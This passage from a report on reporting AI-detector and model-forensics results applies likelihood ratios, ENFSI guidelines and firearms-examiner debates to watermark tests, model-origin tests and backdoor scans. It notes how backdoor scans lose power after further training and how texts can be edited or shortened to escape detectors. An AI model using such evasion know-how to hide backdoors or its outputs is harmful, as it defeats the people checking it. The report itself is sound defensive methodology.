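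Raising the detection rate to 80% would increase the LR of a flag only from 12 to 16, but it would halve the LR of an unflagged text to 0.21. The floor therefore matters more for clearing texts than for flagging them. A better rule for this case might report a flag with its LR and return no conclusion, instead of "human", for an unflagged text. At ten tokens, even a flag has an LR of only about 2, so abstaining on every text makes sense.

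### The dispute over firearms examiners

Firearms examiners have argued for years about how to count inconclusive results. They compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases and report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. Epstein (2020) describes serving on a Brooklyn jury in 2009 that convicted two men after an expert matched shell casings to a gun from their car. The expert gave the impression that a mismatch was almost impossible, and no juror questioned the testimony during deliberations.

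Published error rates seem to support such confidence. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) estimates false-positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. But these rates depend on how researchers count inconclusive results. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, recalculated the error rates of several studies. One of them, from 2014, had 218 examiners compare cartridge cases from Ruger pistols:

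| True answer | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 737 | 1,421 | 2,180 |

The same counts give very different false-positive rates:

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 / 2,180 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Errors | 759 / 2,180 | 34.8% |

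Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, found an even wider range of error rates for bullets. Among examiners who sometimes ruled out a gun based on fine marks, the error rate was 0.8% if inconclusive results counted as correct, 1.8% if they were left out, and 58% if they counted as errors.

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in *(Mis)use of Scientific Measurements in Forensic Science* (2020) that an inconclusive result can be a mistake. Under their proposal, a panel of experts or the consensus of a study's participants would decide which comparisons contain enough information for a conclusion, and an examiner who called one of those inconclusive would have made an error (summarised in Swofford, Lund and colleagues, *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, 2024). Critics replied that this measures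 agreement between examiners, who can all be wrong together. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler argued that an inconclusive result makes no claim about the gun, so it cannot be right or wrong.

Hofmann and colleagues recommend separate failure rates for firearms examiners and for the whole process. An inconclusive result counts as a failure only in the process rate, because an examiner may be right to give no conclusion when a gun leaves poor marks, but the court still doesn't get an answer.

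They also found that in some regions examiners give far more inconclusive results when the guns differ. In the table above, an inconclusive result was 33.5 times as common for different guns as for the same gun. It was therefore strong evidence against a match, even though "inconclusive" normally means that the evidence favors neither side. Different guns produce more inconclusive results partly because some laboratories, including the FBI's, do not allow examiners to eliminate a gun on fine marks alone unless they have a gun of the same make and model to test.

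The opposite can happen in fingerprint comparison. In a study that Luby and Kadane reanalysed, inconclusive results were 2.2 times as common when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers.

Luby and Kadane try to separate inconclusive results caused by the examiner from those caused by the material. Suppose eight examiners each judge four items and a quarter of the results are inconclusive. The examiners are the cause if two of them called every item inconclusive and the other six never did, whereas the item is the cause if all eight called the same item inconclusive and reached a conclusion on the rest. Real data fall in between, so they compare how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners with how much it varies between items.

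For pairs with different sources, they attribute 15.5% of inconclusive results to the examiners in the fingerprint study and 74% in the bullet study (again among examiners who sometimes used fine marks to rule out a match). Counting only those inconclusive results as failures gives failure rates of about 3% and 43%. The gap may be partly due to the test items, because the fingerprint study may have used a wider mix of easy and hard comparisons. Developers of AI detectors could run the same analysis by giving several detectors the same texts or models and recording which ones abstain.

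### Following a method and performing well

Swofford and colleagues at NIST argue that the dispute over inconclusive results confuses whether the examiner followed the procedure (method conformance) with how well the procedure distinguishes true cases from false ones (method performance). An inconclusive result is neither correct nor incorrect, but it can be appropriate or inappropriate under the procedure's rules.

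Suppose a laboratory adopts Janga and Zhan's rule with an 80% floor, and an analyst reports that a 50-token text is machine-written. The report is inappropriate even if it is correct, because the validated procedure would have returned no conclusion, and the laboratory's published error rates do not apply to the report. The same would be true of a DNA analyst's report that ignored the laboratory's stochastic threshold.

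An appropriate result can still be useless. Swofford and colleagues imagine a method that calls every comparison inconclusive. Its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0%, but it gives a court no information. They therefore recommend publishing the full table of results for same-source and different-source comparisons, as in the Ruger study, instead of two error rates. In their example, two invented methods have identical error rates of 1%, but inconclusive results are four times as common for different sources under one method and for the same source under the other. A reader who saw only the error rates could not tell whether an inconclusive result was evidence for the same source or for different sources.

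Reporting the full table is better than choosing one official way to count, because readers can calculate any of the disputed rates from it. The table doesn't show how many inconclusive results are too many, because that depends on what people use the detector for.

### Misuse in both directions

Developers and examiners can make a method look more accurate by abstaining on hard cases. *How to make better forensic decisions* describes an inconclusive option as a second cutoff, with cases between the two cutoffs left undecided. Noise makes mistakes most likely in those cases, so a validation study that leaves them out has little data on how the method handles difficult material. *The Neglected Error* (2024) notes that calling a comparison inconclusive instead of an elimination can also artificially lower the false-negative rate.

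People may also abstain more in a test than at work. In the bullet study, 51% of responses reached no conclusion, whereas firearms examiners surveyed by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022) reported inconclusive results in about 20% of casework. The test material may have been harder, and participants did not have the gun. But Luby and Kadane suggest that examiners may be more cautious when they know that a low error rate would help their profession. A detector's developer has a similar incentive to make the detector abstain more often on a benchmark than in the product, in which case the published error rate would not apply to the product.

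If a school or a model-hosting site treated "no conclusion" as "cleared", anyone could pass by submitting a text too short to test, or by changing a model until it fell outside the validation range. Treating "no conclusion" as suspicious would be just as wrong, because it would penalise everyone who writes short answers. Luby and Kadane cite work reporting that prosecutors may use inconclusive firearms results as evidence of guilt, although in the Ruger study such results pointed away from guilt.

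Developers can make both kinds of misuse easier to spot by publishing how often a detector abstains, by condition and by true answer. For Binoculars with a 50% floor, Janga and Zhan's results give this table:

| Text | True author | Flagged | Not flagged | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | Machine | 59.1% | 40.9% | 0% |
| 200 tokens | Human | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0% |
| 10 to 100 tokens | Machine | 0% | 0% | 100% |
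| 10 to 100 tokens | Human | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At each length tested, the detector abstains equally often on human and machine texts, so an abstention is not evidence about the author. If the rates in the last column differed between human and machine texts of the same length, an abstention would have its own likelihood ratio, which the examiner should report. A full version of the table would have separate rows for each source of text and each generating model. It would also give the reason for each abstention, since a text that is too short needs a different remedy from one in an untested language.

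## What should the report say?

An examiner reporting on a changed model or text can borrow from forensic scientists' guidelines for reporting uncertain evidence to courts and from the European Union's requirements for tools that detect AI-generated content. Neither deals specifically with tests of a model's origin or scans for backdoors. The forensic guidelines are probably more useful, because they explain how to judge the strength of a result, while the EU's requirements mostly concern whether a tool works and who can use it.

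### Forensic reporting rules

A detailed guideline comes from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, ENFSI (2015). It covers evaluative reports, which assess how strongly the findings support one account of events over another, and it has four requirements:

- Balance: the examiner weighs the findings against at least two competing hypotheses.
- Logic: the report gives the probability of the findings under each hypothesis, not the probability of the hypotheses.
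- Robustness: the report can withstand cross-examination.
- Transparency: readers can follow the reasoning from the findings to the conclusion.

The conclusion has to be a likelihood ratio (LR) or a phrase based on one. An examiner who cannot assign an LR can still describe the findings in a technical report, but cannot say how strong they are as evidence.

Many AI detectors produce only a score or a p-value. ENFSI allows examiners to use statistical tests such as Student's t-test to describe findings, but not to assess their strength. By the same reasoning, a report can present the p-value from a watermark test as a finding, but not as the conclusion.

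When the dispute is about what somebody did, ENFSI also asks examiners to list the possible results before testing and estimate how probable each would be under each hypothesis. If the test is unlikely to distinguish between the hypotheses, the examiners tell the client. An auditor could likewise warn a client before a backdoor scan that a clean result may be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor if nobody knows how much further training it has had.

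The ENFSI guideline is a recommendation. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), a newer international standard, is also voluntary. Its parts on interpretation and reporting came out in June 2025. The interpretation part applies to all forensic disciplines, whether an opinion comes from human judgement or a statistical model, so it could cover an AI detector used in a court case. ISO says the reporting part is meant to help make reports complete, unambiguous and impartial, among other things. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code sets reporting requirements for the forensic activities it covers.

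### Putting a likelihood ratio into words

ENFSI gives this scale as an illustration, with two ways to word each step:

| LR | Support for the first hypothesis over the alternative | The findings are ... under the first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | equally probable |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | appreciably more probable |
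| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | far more probable |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong | exceedingly more probable |

The examiner has to assign the likelihood ratio (LR) before choosing the phrase that describes it. A laboratory should use one scale for every kind of evidence, so that "moderate support" from a watermark test means the same as "moderate support" from DNA. SWGDAM describes verbal scales as conventions that arise through consensus, and the boundaries between phrases have no deeper justification.

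The phrase "very strong" covers LRs that can differ by a factor of 100, and the scale has no phrase for an LR of 1.5. People can also misremember the scale. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites ENFSI for calling LRs between 1,000 and 10,000 "moderately strong", but ENFSI's phrase is "strong". A report should therefore print the LR beside the phrase. ENFSI requires at least the LR's order of magnitude.

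### What readers understand

"Weak support" for one hypothesis means that the findings are up to ten times more probable under that hypothesis than under the other. ENFSI warns that readers may take the phrase as support for the other hypothesis, and experiments with mock jurors have found the same misreading. ENFSI advises stating the alternative explicitly and adding a comment wherever a reader could be misled.

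Researchers have not established which format lay readers understand best. They have tested numerical likelihood ratios, match probabilities and phrases such as "strong support", but have hardly tested wording that states the comparison directly, such as "much more probable if the model generated the text than if a person wrote it". That wording seems harder to misread because it names both hypotheses, but this is a guess.

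Readers who see only error rates may forget that the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common machine-written texts are. Counts make this visible. If a model wrote 50 of a school's 1,000 essays, a detector with a false-positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 40% would flag 19 human essays and 20 machine-written ones. To calculate these counts, however, the examiner has to assume how many essays a model wrote.

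A laboratory could easily test its wording by showing a draft to a few outsiders and asking them which hypothesis the result favours, how strongly, and which questions it leaves unanswered.

### What EU law requires of detectors

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

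The law does not prescribe how a detector should word its results. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June, gives more detail. According to the Commission, signing the code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove that a provider complies with the law. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the code adequate in July. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) followed on 20 July and offer practical guidance on the legal obligations.

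Providers that sign the code must present detection results clearly and, where technically feasible, state whether a result comes from a watermark, metadata or another technique. A user can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result with a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the content. The hash is a short string calculated from the file, and changing one character of the file would change it, so a reader can use it to check that the result belongs to that exact file.

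PYMNTS reported that an earlier draft of the code called for detectors that let users verify content "with confidence scores". The final code requires neither a confidence score nor a likelihood ratio. Little is lost if the scores would have been uncalibrated, but a provider could apparently meet the presentation rules with a screen that reads "watermark detected".

The code requires providers to measure error rates on content of different lengths and kinds, and again after changes such as word substitution, paraphrase and repeated translation. Providers that follow it should therefore have many of the figures an examiner needs, but they don't have to report them with each result.

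The code requires providers to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but allows them to restrict the detector to verified experts for now because its results can be misleading. Forensic detection looks for AI-generated content without relying on a mark, and the European Commission considered it too immature to meet the law's quality requirements.

### Pattern, origin and conduct

A report can make claims at three levels, and each needs evidence that the one before it does not provide.

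| Claim | Example | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern is present | The text has more green tokens than chance would explain | A correct false-positive rate |
| It came from this model | This provider's model generated the text | How often the pattern appears for other reasons, such as quotation or forgery |
| This party copied or misused the model | The student broke the school's rules | Who used the model, and what the rules or licence allowed |

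ENFSI describes a similar problem in a sexual assault case. The suspect has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes that the DNA is the victim's, so a huge LR supporting that doesn't help determine how it got there, but a court could mistake it for strong evidence of assault.

The same can happen with a watermark. Suppose the result is 1,000 times more probable if a particular model generated the essay than if it did not. The student admits running the essay through a permitted translation tool built on that model. If a watermark this strong would appear in 90% of essays that the model wrote from scratch and 80% of those it translated, the LR for breaking the rules is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. (These numbers are invented.)

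A company may have an innocent reason for using a model that descends from another company's. It may have a licence, or may have downloaded the model from somebody who claimed to own it. Jia and colleagues similarly point out that a valid record of a photograph's file history does not establish that the event in the picture took place.

ENFSI forbids examiners from switching to an easier question when they run short of data, because the level of the claim should depend on what is in dispute and not on which data are available. In its example, an examiner expected to find many fragments from both sheets of a broken double-glazed window on the suspect's clothes but found only two, both matching one sheet. The examiner still has to assess how well that result fits the accusation that the suspect kicked the window in, not just whether the two fragments came from one sheet.

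Likewise, if a company is accused of fine-tuning an entire model, but only one of the 32 layers in its model matches the supposed parent, the report has to account for the other 31.

### What to include

The table lists nine items for a report on a changed model or text. The middle column comes from the ENFSI guideline. The last column contains proposals inferred from how these detectors fail, and they are not part of any standard.

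| Item | What the guideline asks for | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Competing hypotheses | At least two, based on the dispute | The level of the claim, and rival explanations such as distillation or shared training data |
| Material and access | Items received and examined, and any limits on access | The exact version or hash, and whether the examiner had weights, probabilities or only text |
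| Changes to the material | The background information used | Separate lists of known, suspected and unknown changes |
| Result | Significant findings | The false-positive rate, and whether it comes from a proof or from a stated number of innocent cases |
| Detection rate | No specific rule | A rate for each type and strength of change, with the number of independent cases |
| Validation range | A valid, established method | Whether this case falls inside the range, and how the examiner checked |
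| Strength of evidence | An LR or a phrase based on it | A range of LRs under named assumptions if the changes are unknown |
| Other tests | All results, including tests that found nothing | Failed runs, and any prompts or thresholds tried and dropped |
| What could alter the conclusion | A warning that new information may require a new assessment | The specific information, such as drafts or training logs, and its likely effect |

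Some of the additions have support elsewhere. Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that US federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate, among other factors, before admitting expert evidence. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls for methods calibrated and validated under casework conditions. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* accepts reporting an LR as a range, and gives the example of fibres that provide "between 10 to 100 times more support" for one location than another.

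The report should list the other tests that were run, because 20 independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, have about an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm on a model with no problem. If the report described only the positive test, readers would see only the 1% rate.

### Three model statements

All the numbers in these examples are invented.

The first concerns a positive watermark test on an essay that somebody may have edited:

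| Overclaim | Supported statement |
|---|---|
| The detector found the provider's watermark with 99.97% confidence. The student used AI to write this essay. | Of the 300 tokens scored, 180 were green. About 3 in 10,000 unmarked texts of this length would have at least as many. We do not know how heavily anyone edited the essay. If unedited text from this model is 75% green and 20% to 60% of the signal survived, the result is about 80 to 420 times more probable for a marked text than for an unmarked one. If more than about 78% survived, it favours an unmarked text. We did not examine who used the model or whether the rules allowed it. |

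The overclaim comes from treating a p-value of 0.0003 as a 99.97% probability, then inferring the student's conduct from a pattern in the text. On ENFSI's scale, the supported range is moderate to moderately strong. The examiner still has to justify the assumption of 20% to 60%, perhaps with experiments on similar edits.

In the next example, an auditor compares a suspect model's answers with those of its supposed parent, Model P:

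| Overclaim | Supported statement |
|---|---|
| Statistical testing proves (p < 0.001) that Company B stole Model P. | The suspect chose the same next token as Model P on 34% of 2,000 prompts, compared with 29% for the closest of 12 control models. In validation, this test flagged 48 of 60 known fine-tunes of Model P and 6 of 200 unrelated models. A positive result is therefore about 27 times more probable for such a fine-tune than for an unrelated model. The test also flagged 5 of 10 models trained separately on Model P's data, so it barely distinguishes fine-tuning from shared data. These rates may not apply if the suspect had heavier fine-tuning than the models in our validation set. We did not examine Company B's licence. |

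The LR depends heavily on the choice of alternative. Against a model trained separately on the same data, it is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. With only ten such models, the uncertainty in their false-positive rate alone would allow an LR from about 1 to 4. A report that gave only the LR of 27 would be misleading if Company B's defence was that both companies had used the same public dataset.

The last example is a clean backdoor scan of a model with an unknown history:

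| Overclaim | Supported statement |
|---|---|
| The scan found no backdoors. The model is safe to deploy. | We scanned for backdoors triggered by short phrases and found none. We also tested the scan on 30 models whose backdoors still worked. It flagged 27 before further training, 12 after 10,000 more training examples and 3 after 100,000. At each stage it flagged 2 of 100 clean models. A clean result is therefore about 10 times more probable for a clean model than for a backdoored one if there was no further training, but only 1.6 times after 10,000 examples and 1.1 times after 100,000. We do not know how much further training this model had, so the scan may be almost no evidence that it is clean. |

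The report should also say which kind of trigger the scan covers, because a clean result is no evidence about backdoors with other kinds of trigger, such as a topic.

### Is this too much detail?

People may not read a long report in full, so the LR and its main condition should go in the opening paragraph and the validation tables in an annex. The EU code similarly encourages providers to offer detailed results in tiers to avoid confusing the public. The risk is that the summary leaves out its conditions. If the watermark summary kept "80 to 420 times" but dropped the assumption about editing, it could mislead readers.

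Detail can also help people avoid detection. For example, a table showing that a scan misses most backdoors after 100,000 training examples could help someone hide one. Examiners can reduce this risk by keeping secret keys, fingerprint prompts and exact test triggers confidential while still publishing the detection rates. An expert for the other side could inspect the confidential material under a court order or a confidentiality agreement.

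Withholding detection rates would do little to prevent evasion when the detector is public, because an evader can keep editing a text until the detector stops flagging it. The EU code generally requires free public access to detectors for content that the public may see, and encourages limits on the number of requests. Withholding the rates may be more effective for a private detector. But a defendant who cannot see how often a test fails cannot challenge it, so an examiner who withholds the rates from the public should still give them to the parties.

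### When somebody has to decide

A school, a court or a model-hosting site eventually needs a yes or a no. The examiner can report the strength of the evidence and leave that decision to them. Negroni and colleagues describe this division of labour for fake speech, where the examiner provides the LR and the court sets the threshold from the prior odds and the costs of each mistake. In a school, the rule would be to act if

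LR > (cost of acting wrongly / cost of missing a case) × prior odds against

Suppose the school believes that a model wrote one essay in ten, so the prior odds against are 9 to 1. If it considers a false accusation 20 times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 20 × 9, or 180. The watermark result ranges from 80 to 420, which includes 180, so the school should ask for drafts before deciding. If the only consequence is a conversation with the student, and a needless one is a tenth as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 0.1 × 9, or 0.9, and the same evidence easily justifies a conversation. Even with a result above 180, the school would have established only that the model generated the text, and would still need evidence that the student broke a rule.

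*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) applies the same idea to military decisions. It proposes that a commander should be at least 95% sure that material is authentic before using force in a populated area, but only 70% sure before a reversible response without force. Raising the threshold with the possible harm makes sense, but the paper's method for obtaining a likelihood ratio in court cases is doubtful. It divides a combined score by one minus that score, so 0.95 becomes a likelihood ratio of 19 whatever the detector's error rates are. This is valid only if the score is a calibrated probability based on even prior odds.

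Some lawyers object to LRs altogether. In *Algorithms on Trial*, Sallavaci quotes critics who say that LRs usurp the jury's role and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci replies that these critics misunderstand what forensic evidence is for. The reply is convincing if the expert reports only how probable the findings are under each hypothesis. It would be weaker if the expert also chose the prior odds or the threshold, because the expert would then be making part of the jury's decision.

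An institution should write its decision rule before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could adjust the threshold to suit the person accused. The rule also has to cover cases where the range of LRs crosses the threshold or the detector returns no conclusion. A school could then ask for drafts, and a hosting site could request training records or order another test.
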